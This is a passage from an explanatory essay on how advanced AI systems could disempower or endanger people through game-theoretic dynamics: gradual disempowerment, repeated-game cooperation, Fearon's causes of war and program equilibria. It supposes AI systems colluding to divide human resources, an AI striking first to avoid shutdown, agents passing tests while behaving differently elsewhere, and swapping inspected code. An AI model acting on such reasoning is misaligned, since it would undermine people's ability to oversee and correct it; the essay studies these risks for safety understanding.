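In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broader argument, called gradual disempowerment. States and companies look after people partly because they need them. Governments need people's taxes and work, companies need workers and customers, and both need enough consent to avoid strikes and revolts. If AI can do the work, these institutions have less reason to serve people, even if nobody decides to neglect them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on income from resources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens.

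Suppose human work produces 60 per cent of a country's income and the government taxes it at 30 per cent. If everyone stopped working, the government would lose revenue equal to 18 per cent of national income. If human work produced only 2 per cent, the loss would be 0.6 per cent. People might be richer, but they would have lost most of their power to pressure the government by striking.

When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to keep influence in others. People who contribute little to the economy may have less say in politics, and a government that depends on automated companies may write rules that suit those companies. AI-generated media could change what people want. Aligning each AI with the organisation that uses it would not solve this, because the organisation might have stopped serving people. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become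 permanent. They add that it could plausibly lead to extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to live well.

Some critics accept much of this but expect power to end up with a few people rather than with no one. One commenter on LessWrong assumed that developers could keep AI systems from telling serious lies, that these systems would not gain strong property rights, and that there would be no global war. Under those conditions, the commenter argued, human shareholders would still own the companies and receive most of the proceeds, as they do now. The commenter added that if people were starving while AI systems built gold statues, a politician could easily win an election by promising to stop it.

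One of the paper's authors replied that shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and that much corporate harm doesn't depend on outright lies. A chief executive who notices that the company is causing harm may also be unable to stop while its rivals do the same. This explains how harmful practices could continue, but doesn't show that every owner would become unable to spend money on human survival.

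Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the opposition it would provoke. People act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off a political upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a social singularity. It could slow or redirect AI, but it could also lead to serious conflict.

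Historical examples of resistance come from periods when employers and governments still needed people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that this need is shrinking, resistance will work best early, before most people have felt much harm. Jedlička's point about expectations therefore matters, because fear of what is coming could make people act while they still have influence.

Like the dispute between Critch and Christiano, this one partly depends on how well AI systems bargain. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a LessWrong post, one of Kulveit's co-authors said that even perfectly aligned personal AI representatives might not solve collective action problems. He was unsure, and thought the answer depended on whether these problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined neighbouring communities in an arms race, each with a superb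 AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first. The weaker sides might also reject a complicated agreement because they feared it would eventually leave them powerless.

### When the world reacts to the optimiser

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the way developers train AI makes collective failures more likely. Developers mostly train and test AI systems on data and scoring rules that do not react to what the systems do. But once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response to it. The paper describes training that ignores these responses as "solipsistic", meaning that it treats the AI as the only agent in the world.

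In one example, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to get more seats for their users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to demand that does not exist. On a Friday evening, hundreds of people cannot get dinner while fully booked restaurants have empty tables, even though each system has done exactly what its designers asked.

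Trivedi and colleagues define the train-test-deploy gap as a system's expected performance on historical data minus its expected performance once others have responded to it. Suppose that, judging by past data, 100 phantom bookings would gain a system's users 20 extra seats. If those users then lose 30 seats to overbooking, they end up 10 seats worse off, and the gap is 20 − (−10), or 30. If they lose only 15, they are still 5 seats better off, and the gap is 15.

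Only the larger loss makes the phantom bookings self-undermining. Trivedi and colleagues call a change self-undermining when it improves performance on historical data but worsens it in the real world. They prove that this happens if others adapt in ways that harm the system and their response is strong enough to outweigh the change's direct gain. In some cases, others' responses help the system instead. Trivedi and colleagues also mention pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, but in that case each seller gains from its rivals' response and customers pay more.

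An AI system can also move a group from a good equilibrium to a bad one. Suppose the two hunters in the earlier stag hunt each think the other is 80 per cent likely to hunt stag. If a new AI system lowered that estimate to 70 per cent, both would switch to hare and each hunter's payoff would fall by 1. Their trust might then be hard to restore, because each would have seen the other hunting hare.

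Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a sufficiently capable AI could avoid these failures by predicting how everyone would respond. They argue that no past data can show how people will react to a system unlike any before it, and that their reactions could combine in an enormous number of ways. People may also react to the prediction itself. Investors, for example, trade on any reliable pattern in share prices until it disappears. If the AI tries to model what others believe about it, it must also model what they believe about its model, and so on. At some point it has to stop and treat the rest as fixed, which repeats the original mistake.

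Useful prediction is still possible despite these difficulties. Suppose that when an app forecasts x cars on a road, 1,000 − x turn up. A forecast of 800 would be wrong, because only 200 cars would come, but a forecast of 500 would be right. Prediction is harder when someone gains by proving it wrong, as a footballer does by shooting away from the side the goalkeeper has chosen. Even then, a superintelligence could defeat people without perfect forecasts, as long as it predicted them better than they predicted it.

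Trivedi and colleagues also argue that accurate prediction would not make an AI's decisions legitimate. People in open societies expect to be able to challenge important decisions, and may resist or withdraw if they can't. This is a good reason to build AI systems that take part in shared institutions, but the prospect of resistance would not restrain a system powerful enough to ignore it.

### Which of these failures could kill everyone

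The failures that Trivedi and colleagues describe are mostly bad or unstable outcomes, such as wasted tables and market crashes. The responses that cause these failures can also protect people, because an AI that tries to exploit people gains less if they adapt quickly and could do much more harm if they adapt too slowly. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system in days, while people and institutions may take months or years to adjust.

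Gradual disempowerment could leave most people poor and powerless, but extinction would require everyone who still controlled resources to let the last people die. If the world economy grew 100-fold, 1 per cent of its output would equal today's entire output. A few owners who cared about people could therefore keep many alive, unless industry had made the air unbreathable.

The production web ends in extinction only because its companies keep destroying what people need after the danger is obvious. Critch also describes a much faster version, in which AI-run organisations begin covering the Earth with factories in the second year, and each factory builds five more every day. If none stopped, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. People would have little time to correct even a small mistake, but Christiano's question about why the systems would keep going still applies.

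Another of Critch's stories involves no AI with hostile or unintended goals. Two countries each program their defences to respond to any attack by destroying the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions and starts a war that neither country wanted. More reliable detectors or a less drastic retaliation policy would make this less likely. Everyone dies in the story, but a real war of this kind would probably leave survivors in remote places.

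He also describes a slower war in which both sides reluctantly keep building robots that hunt enemy civilians, until nobody is left. The robots would be following orders, so aligning them with their commanders would not help. But this scenario requires the governments to keep fighting while their populations disappear, even though they could save the remaining people by agreeing to stop.

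## When repeated dealings keep powerful agents cooperative

Each government in Critch's slow war can stop fighting for a week, see whether the enemy stops too, and start again if it doesn't, which prisoners in separate cells cannot do. An agent that expects to meet a partner again can make its behaviour depend on what the partner did last time. Even a completely selfish partner then has a reason to cooperate, because if it betrays the agent now, it will lose the agent's cooperation later.

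Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end, and each follows a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. Their choice depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this one's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 when it comes one round later and 8.1 when it comes two rounds later. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

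Let T be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. A player facing grim trigger can expect:

- From cooperating for ever: R/(1 − δ)
- From defecting now: T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the earlier payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A player who defects gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.5, those later losses are worth 2 points in total, the same as the gain. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people play against an AI, T, R and P are 37, 30 and 17, so the threshold is 0.35.

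The discount factor also has to include the chance that the players never meet again. If a player gives the next round a weight of 0.95 but thinks there is only a 90 per cent chance of it happening, the effective discount factor is 0.855. If both players know which round is last, they defect from the start. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

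People respond to the prospect of another round much as the theory predicts. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had volunteers play prisoner's dilemmas with a random chance of continuing after each round, and they cooperated more when another round was more likely.

### The folk theorem

The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) summarises the result: sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible and individually rational payoffs in equilibrium. Payoffs are feasible if some pattern of play would produce them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure when the others try to minimise its payoff. In the dilemma above, that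 minimum is 1 per round.

The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and so are some very unequal arrangements. Suppose Row defects in every second round while Column always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. Row averages 4 per round and Column 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, Column does best to keep cooperating, because permanent defection would give it only 1 per round.

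Players also need some trust. In the main game that Proto and colleagues ran with students, the threshold was only 8 per cent, yet cooperation was mostly low when the chance of another round was 50 per cent. A player who cooperates first loses out if the partner was going to defect anyway. Repetition therefore helps by making a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, but players who don't trust each other may still defect.

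### Tit for tat

In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to two tournaments, in which every program played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second 63. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. Axelrod credited its success to five qualities: it never defected first, it retaliated, it forgave, it did not try to outscore its opponent, and it was easy to understand.

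Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code working again and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs. A more elaborate relative of it, submitted by Otto Borufsen, won 31 per cent, so Axelrod might have had a different winner with other luck. The field also suited tit for tat. Many entrants knew that it had won the first tournament and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it, and on average the programs cooperated 75 per cent of the time.

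Mistakes cause tit for tat more trouble. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another accident changes the pattern. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, cooperation fell to 65 per cent. Borufsen's program, which had ways to escape such cycles, came tenth, ahead of tit for tat.

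They also ran a tournament with 272 strategies, and computers had produced most of the leading ones through training. These strategies cooperated with one another but seemed to exploit weaker opponents. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. This result is less comforting than Axelrod's for people facing a more capable AI, because the trained strategies cooperated only with opponents that could resist exploitation.

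### Nowak's five rules

The biologist Martin Nowak described five ways cooperation can evolve and found a simple condition for each. In his model, a cooperator gives up an amount c so that someone else gains an amount b.

| Mechanism | Condition | If c is 1 and b is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatedness is greater than c/b | Relatedness above 0.2 |
| Direct reciprocity | The chance of meeting again is greater than c/b | A chance above 20% |
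| Indirect reciprocity | The chance of knowing a partner's reputation is greater than c/b | A chance above 20% |
| Network reciprocity | b/c is greater than the average number of neighbours | Fewer than 5 neighbours |
| Group selection | b/c is greater than 1 + (maximum group size ÷ number of groups) | More than 5 groups if each has up to 20 members |

Nowak's rules describe which behaviour spreads through a population, while the discount-factor condition describes what a selfish agent would choose. For direct reciprocity, both give the same threshold. If helping costs the helper c and gives the recipient b, then T is b, R is b − c and P is 0, so (T − R)/(T − P) equals c/b, as in Nowak's rule.

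Several of these mechanisms could make AI systems cooperate without protecting people. Kin selection favours help between copies of the same model, as Hamilton's rule implies. Under group selection, groups of cooperators grow and split faster than groups of defectors, which could favour AI teams whose members are loyal to each other and ruthless towards everyone else. Network reciprocity depends on cooperators forming small clusters, and an AI agent that deals with thousands of partners has too many neighbours for that. Direct and indirect reciprocity are the most promising for people, because they can work between strangers who have nothing in common.

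### Whether AI systems could be held to account

Reciprocity requires partners who can recognise each other, see and remember what the other did, and punish defection in time. AI systems would meet some of these requirements better than people do and others much worse.

Recognition may be the hardest condition to meet. A defector who can return under a new name escapes punishment. In the dilemma above, a 50 per cent chance of returning unrecognised raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67, and a 90 per cent chance raises it to 0.91. Anyone who controls an AI model can start another copy under a new account. Retraining causes the opposite problem, because the name stays the same while the behaviour changes, so a good record is weak evidence of how the system will behave now.

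Retraining also shortens an agent's future. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.99 but faces a 50 per cent chance each round that its developer will replace it with a system with different goals. If it cares only about what it can achieve itself, its effective discount factor is just under 0.5, and it will defect. The power to retrain an AI is an important safeguard, but an AI that expects to lose its goals soon has little reason to protect its reputation.

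Copying can also weaken reputation by letting an agent betray many partners before they can warn each other. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a proof that a reputation system can sustain cooperation as repeated play does if the game is likely enough to continue. Suppose an agent has ten partners who share information. If it betrays one, it gains 2 and then loses 2 per round with each of the ten, so a discount factor of only 0.09 is enough to deter it. But if it uses ten copies to betray all of them in the same round, it gains 20, and the discount factor needed to deter it goes back up to 0.5.

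Partners must also be able to see what an agent did. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitoring. Monitoring is perfect when everyone sees every action, public when everyone sees the same imperfect signal, and private when each player sees only its own signal. Theorists have proved versions of the folk theorem for all three. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) describes work on games in which players see only their neighbours' moves. Some of that work assumes that everyone can also communicate publicly.

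Punishing the first suspicious event is a mistake when signals are imperfect. Suppose honest behaviour looks like a defection 10 per cent of the time. Grim trigger would end cooperation after about ten rounds even if nobody had cheated. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) proposes that players run a statistical test and punish only when the evidence of cheating is strong enough. A player could look at ten rounds and punish if at least five looked bad. An honest partner would fail this test about 0.2 per cent of the time, while a cheat whose actions looked bad 60 per cent of the time would fail it 83 per cent of the time. The drawback is that the cheat gets ten rounds before anyone responds.

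Memory is where AI systems have the clearest advantage, provided that their developers give it to them. A player that cannot respond to the past can only play the single game over and over, in which case defection is always best. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* therefore concludes that an agent's design and discount factor affect the outcome at least as much as the way it learns. An AI agent that begins every task with a blank record cannot reward or punish anyone. One with a complete log would not misremember who defected first, and it could show the log to a new partner. If other agents had signed the entries, the log would also be hard to forge, although it would not reveal anything the agent had done elsewhere. (Agents that could read each other's code might not need a history at all.)

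### Speed and patience

Frequent meetings should help agents cooperate, but they do not cancel out a bad starting position. An agent that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year has a discount factor of 0.9 if it meets its partner once a year and about 0.9997 if they meet every day, so daily meetings make it give more weight to the next one. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, proved a folk theorem for players who meet more and more often while their yearly discount rate and the speed at which their circumstances change stay the same. They found that what these players can achieve usually depends on where they start.

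Speed is more worrying when only one side has it, because a fast AI could do a great deal before people noticed. But a delay in punishment may not by itself make betrayal worthwhile for a patient agent. If the punishment, once it starts, lasts for ever, the agent doesn't gain by defecting as long as it gives payoffs after the delay at least half the weight of payoffs now. If it discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, punishment could take more than six years to arrive and still deter it. The greater danger is that the agent will use the delay to make punishment impossible.

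### When defection removes the rival

Grim trigger assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. Suppose instead that a surprise defection eliminates the rival with probability q, after which the attacker earns 4 in every round. If the attack fails, the rival is on guard from then on, and both earn 1 per round. Attacking is then worth

5 + δ(1 + 3q)/(1 − δ)

compared with 3/(1 − δ) for cooperating. Cooperation therefore needs a discount factor of at least 2/(4 − 3q).

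The table also shows how much trust a player with a discount factor of 0.9 needs to choose grim trigger over permanent defection at the start. This assumes that if both players attack at once, neither surprises the other and both earn 1 per round.

| Chance that an attack eliminates the rival | Discount factor needed | Trust needed at a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 25% | 0.62 | 26% |
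| 50% | 0.8 | 69% |
| Two-thirds or more | None is enough | None is enough |

At q = 2/3, an attacker expects to average 3 per round after the attack, the same as from cooperating, and gains 2 extra points in the first round, so it attacks. Above two-thirds, patience makes attacking more attractive, because a more patient agent cares more about the long period after its victory. Long horizons, often listed among the reasons to expect good behaviour from AI, therefore help only while the victim can probably strike back.

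The folk theorem has the same limit. Fudenberg and Yamamoto study games in which the players' actions can change the situation they face, and prove the theorem only for cases where no single player can make a change permanent. When a player can, one move may permanently alter what everyone can get, and the game may have little in common with a repeated one. They point out that any game played once can be seen as the first round of a longer game that then enters a state nobody can leave. Human extinction would be such a state, and so would a takeover that people could never reverse.

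*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models two rivals who can divide a prize peacefully in each period or fight over it. Both must pay for arms either way, because they cannot make a lasting agreement to disarm. Fighting destroys part of that period's prize, but the winner gets the whole prize in every later period and the loser gets nothing.

Suppose the prize is 10 per period, each side spends 2 on arms, they are equally strong, and fighting destroys half of the current prize. Peace gives each side 3 per period. War gives each an average of 0.5 in the first period, then an even chance of 10 per period forever. With a discount factor of 0.5, peace is worth 6 and war 5.5. With 0.8, peace is worth 15 and war 20.5, so even identical rivals will fight if they care enough about the future. In McBride and Skaperdas's laboratory experiment, volunteers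 also chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue, especially compared with a game that lasted one round.

*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) found that rivals waste more when they value the future more, when their resources can grow faster and when conflict is more effective. Advanced AI could plausibly let resources grow faster and make conflict more effective.

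These results depend on how much war destroys. *The Costs of Conflict* objects that better-armed rivals do more damage, and that cooperation becomes more likely once a model includes this. If war in the example above halved the prize permanently, the winner would get only 5 per period, and peace would be better at every discount factor. The prospect of mutual destruction can therefore keep patient agents at peace. But an AI that could defeat people without damaging the factories and power stations it wanted would not face that loss.

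### Equal and unequal strength

Hobbes thought that rough equality gave everyone something to fear, and research on reciprocity broadly supports him. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues note that direct reciprocity requires partners equal enough to face similar consequences when they cooperate or defect. According to Nature Asia, they found in models and experiments that extreme inequality prevents cooperation, although some inequality can help if the more productive members of a group also have more to contribute. Hilbe told Nautilus that the harm from too much inequality was their most robust result.

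Inequality can undermine cooperation even if no agent can eliminate another, because a strong agent may lose little when punished. If permanent defection would leave the stronger player with 2.5 per round instead of 1, that player needs a discount factor of at least 0.8 to cooperate. If it would leave the stronger player with 3, the weaker player can't deter defection by threatening to stop cooperating.

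Even when one player has a decisive lead, the weaker player may be able to prevent an attack by giving up part of its share. Suppose the stronger player is certain to win and has a discount factor of 0.9. Attacking would bring it the equivalent of 4.1 points per round. If the weaker player handed over 1.2 of its 3 points each round, the stronger would get 4.2 from peace and the weaker would keep 1.8. This bargain is possible only because the two produce 6 points together, while the winner would produce 4 alone. A weaker player that contributed nothing to production could not make such an offer.

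The lead may also be temporary or still growing. A side that expects to fall behind has a reason to fight while it could still win, because its rival cannot easily promise to hold back once it is stronger. People might therefore try to shut down an AI before it becomes too powerful to stop, and an AI that foresees this might act first.

Several AI systems of similar strength could restrain one another even if people could not restrain any of them. None could be sure of winning a fight, and each would have to consider what the others would do to an aggressor. But the folk theorem implies that they could keep the peace on almost any terms, including terms that divide up what belongs to people. Their threats would protect people only if they also covered attacks on people, and selfish systems would make such threats only if they had something to gain.

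## Commitment, bargaining and collusion between AI systems

Powerful AI systems could harm people by fighting one another or by cooperating too well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes three ways a group of AI systems can fail.

| Failure | The agents' goals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Their actions do not fit together |
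| Conflict | Partly opposed | They miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none |
| Collusion | Partly opposed or the same | They cooperate where people need them to compete |

To show miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Better AI should make such failures rarer, because systems with the same goal can tell each other what they will do. But conflict and collusion come from the agents' interests, so Hammond and colleagues warn that both may get worse as AI becomes more capable.

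### Why rational agents would fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) therefore asked why rational states fight instead of agreeing on a settlement beforehand.

Suppose A would win a war against B with probability 0.6, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, whether or not it wins. A then expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If p is A's chance of winning, the range runs from p minus A's loss from fighting to p plus B's loss from fighting, so a more destructive war widens the range of splits that both prefer. The result holds as long as neither side is risk-seeking and they can divide the prize in any proportion.

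Both sides may prefer a deal to war even if the deal leaves one of them with very little. If A would win a war with probability 0.99 but lose 0.01 of the disputed value by fighting, it will accept no less than 0.98 of that value, which leaves B with at most 0.02. People might therefore lose nearly everything to a superintelligence that could defeat them with little loss to itself, even if it never fought them.

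Fearon found that rational sides might fail to reach a deal because they have private information, cannot commit to keeping the deal, or cannot divide what they are fighting over.

Private information can leave no deal that both sides prefer to war. If war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the prize, and A and B each believe they would win with probability 0.8, each wants at least 0.7 of the prize. Private information can also lead a rational side to risk war. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning is 0.6, but A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that war would do B damage worth 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance that the damage would be only 0.1. B will give up as much as 0.9 if the damage would be high, but only 0.7 if it would be low. A can demand 0.7 and be sure of getting it. If A demands 0.9, it gets 0.9 with probability 0.6 and otherwise a war worth 0.5 to it, for an average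 of 0.74. A therefore demands 0.9 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war. B cannot dissuade A by claiming that the damage would be low, because it would make the same claim if the damage would be high.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced this, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

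Superintelligent advisers could help with some of this. Analysts on the two sides sometimes disagree simply because war is complicated, and better analysis should bring their estimates closer together. Assadi suggests that cryptographic methods could let a country prove one fact about its forces without revealing anything else. But a new AI system may have abilities that nobody outside its laboratory has seen, and a rival cannot count them by satellite as it can missiles. Assadi notes that technology might help deception more than honesty.

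Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing of his three causes of war. Two sides that cannot share a throne can take turns, pay compensation or draw lots. In the first example, a lottery that gave A the prize with probability 0.6 would leave each side 0.1 better off than war. A superintelligence should easily think of such schemes, but a lottery works only if both sides can commit to accepting the result.

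### When one side is growing stronger

Suppose people and an AI divide a prize worth 1 in every round, and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so owning the whole prize forever is worth 10. A war would cost each side 1 and give the winner the whole prize forever. The AI would win a war now with probability 0.2, but would win a war in any later round with probability 0.8.

If people attack now, they can expect 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7. If they wait, war will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 1. Getting 0.1 of the prize per round is worth the same, so they would accept that and the AI can demand the other 0.9. Even if the AI gives them the entire prize this round to keep the peace, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.9, so they attack.

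A permanent split of 75 to 25 in people's favour would have been better for both sides than war. It would be worth 7.5 to people and 2.5 to the AI, compared with 7 and 1 from war. The AI would promise this split today, but by the next round it would gain by demanding more, and people know that. This problem arises even though neither side has misjudged the other, and even if people don't expect the AI to attack them. As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later.

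In this model, whether people have a reason to attack depends on how fast the AI's chance of winning rises. If it rose by only three percentage points a round, they would have no reason to, because the AI could always give up enough of the current prize to make waiting worthwhile. But after 20 rounds, people would still be down to 0.1 per round. The same reasoning applies to a country whose rival is about to build a superintelligence. The rising side can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of what makes it strong, as European states once did when they let their rivals take compensating territory.

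A large advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first, B wins with probability 0.55 if it does, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. To stay at peace, A needs 0.65 of the prize and B needs 0.45, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubted that any real war had started purely for this reason, since the great powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. A cyberattack that could disable a rival's computers without warning might come closer to giving the attacker an advantage this large.

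Superintelligence would help most with indivisible stakes, the least important of Fearon's three causes of war. It might reduce or increase private information. It could make commitment problems much worse by shifting power quickly, unless AI systems can make binding commitments in ways that states cannot.

### Programs that can read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit this program, each gets a payoff of 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players play only once and cannot punish each other later.

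Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that a folk theorem holds for program equilibria in one-off games. As in repeated games, the possible outcomes include very unequal ones.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because an extra space in the other program's code is enough to end cooperation. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues described programs that can cooperate even when their code differs. Such a program searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

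Two of these programs cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious because each seems to be waiting for the other. It follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If there were a proof of it, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

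In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) worked out how eight simple programs, including a proof-based one, would play against one another. They then simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs became more common. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5 per cent of such populations did.

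### Hidden, complicated and replaceable code

These results assume that each player can see the other's real program. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that if each player can always find a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the possible outcomes (leaving aside random strategies) are exactly the equilibria of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. Showing some information does not help unless it reveals how the program will behave.

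An AI that does well on every test of its outward behavior can still act differently elsewhere. Such tests deter it from misbehaving only if it cannot tell them from real situations.

Even when the code is open, it may be too complicated to check. Duclaux and colleagues could not determine the outcomes of two of the pairings among their eight programs, because the results depend on an open problem in logic. The programs are a few lines long, but the formal proofs are about 159,000 lines, most of which AI agents wrote over two months. Assadi observes that if future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may find their code hardly easier to understand than we find our brains.

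Code can also hide malicious behavior. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write such code so that it looks harmless to experts. In 2015 the task was a program to help two countries verify nuclear disarmament. The winning entry changed how much data the program examined, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. Assadi mentions this as a difficulty for "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements.

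An agent may show one program and run another. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists modification after inspection among the main problems for commitments made by showing a program. Suppose an agent secretly replaces its program with one that always defects, and the swap goes unnoticed with probability s. If the other player notices, it defects too. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The swap therefore has an expected payoff of 5s + (1 − s), or 1 + 4s, which is more than the 3 from honesty when s is above one half. Inspectors could deter swaps here by catching more than half of them, but they would need some control over the computer that runs the code, and a superintelligence might be able to take that control from them.

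### Tests with language models

According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), analysing opponents' code worked so poorly before language models that the top three programs in a 2013 tournament ignored it and played at random.

Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave them the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Current models would probably do better. But nobody wrote these strategies to fool a reader, as a dishonest agent would.

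Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other over ten rounds of revision. They told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, they relied more on how the opponent had behaved, much as tit for tat does.

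Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated which type would spread in the long run if higher scores meant more copies, and the result depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established. In a game where players moved around a grid and could take each other's coins, the plain score-maximisers drove out both.

Glass wrote the strategies in ordinary English instead of code. In each round of Glass's game, one player, the dictator, either shares a sum of money equally or takes all of it, and the other has no say. The dictator's strategy may depend on the text of the other player's strategy, so a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) reads both texts and applies the dictator's strategy. Glass entered nine strategies and had each play both roles against all the others. "Mirror", which shares with exactly those strategies that would share with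 it, scored highest. "Selfish", which always takes all the money, came last because only the unconditionally generous strategy shared with it.

The recipient in Glass's game could not retaliate, so the result shows that open strategies can protect the weaker side of an unequal encounter. But every strategy played both dictator and recipient. A superintelligence that never expected to be in the weaker position would have less to fear from a bad reputation.

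Contracts are another way to commit. A fine of 3 for defecting against a cooperator turns the usual prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each player still has to trust the other to cooperate. If the fine goes to the cooperator, the players no longer need that trust, because cooperating with a defector then brings 3 instead of 0. In *CoopEval*, language models propose contracts and vote on which to adopt. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models negotiate terms before a game begins, and another model writes up what they agreed. Outside an experiment, a contract also needs an enforcer that neither side can overpower.

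### The race to commit first

The ability to commit can also make conflict more likely. Suppose two AI systems are dividing 10 units of a resource and get nothing if they fight. Each can insist on 8 or be flexible.

| | Column is flexible | Column insists |
|---|---|---|
| Row is flexible | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Row insists | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Row binds itself to insist and Column finds out in time, Column does best to accept 2. So each wants to commit first. If both commit at once, they fight. In the equilibrium where each chooses at random, each insists 60 per cent of the time, so they fight 36 per cent of the time and average 3.2 instead of 5.

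In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem. Such a race may reward agents for thinking less, because an agent that studies its rival first may discover that the rival has already committed, and then has to give in, while an agent that commits without looking cannot be deterred. So a very intelligent system might make its most important decisions early, when it knows least, and be unable to reverse them. Hammond and colleagues list mistaken commitments and extortion among the risks of letting AI systems bind themselves.

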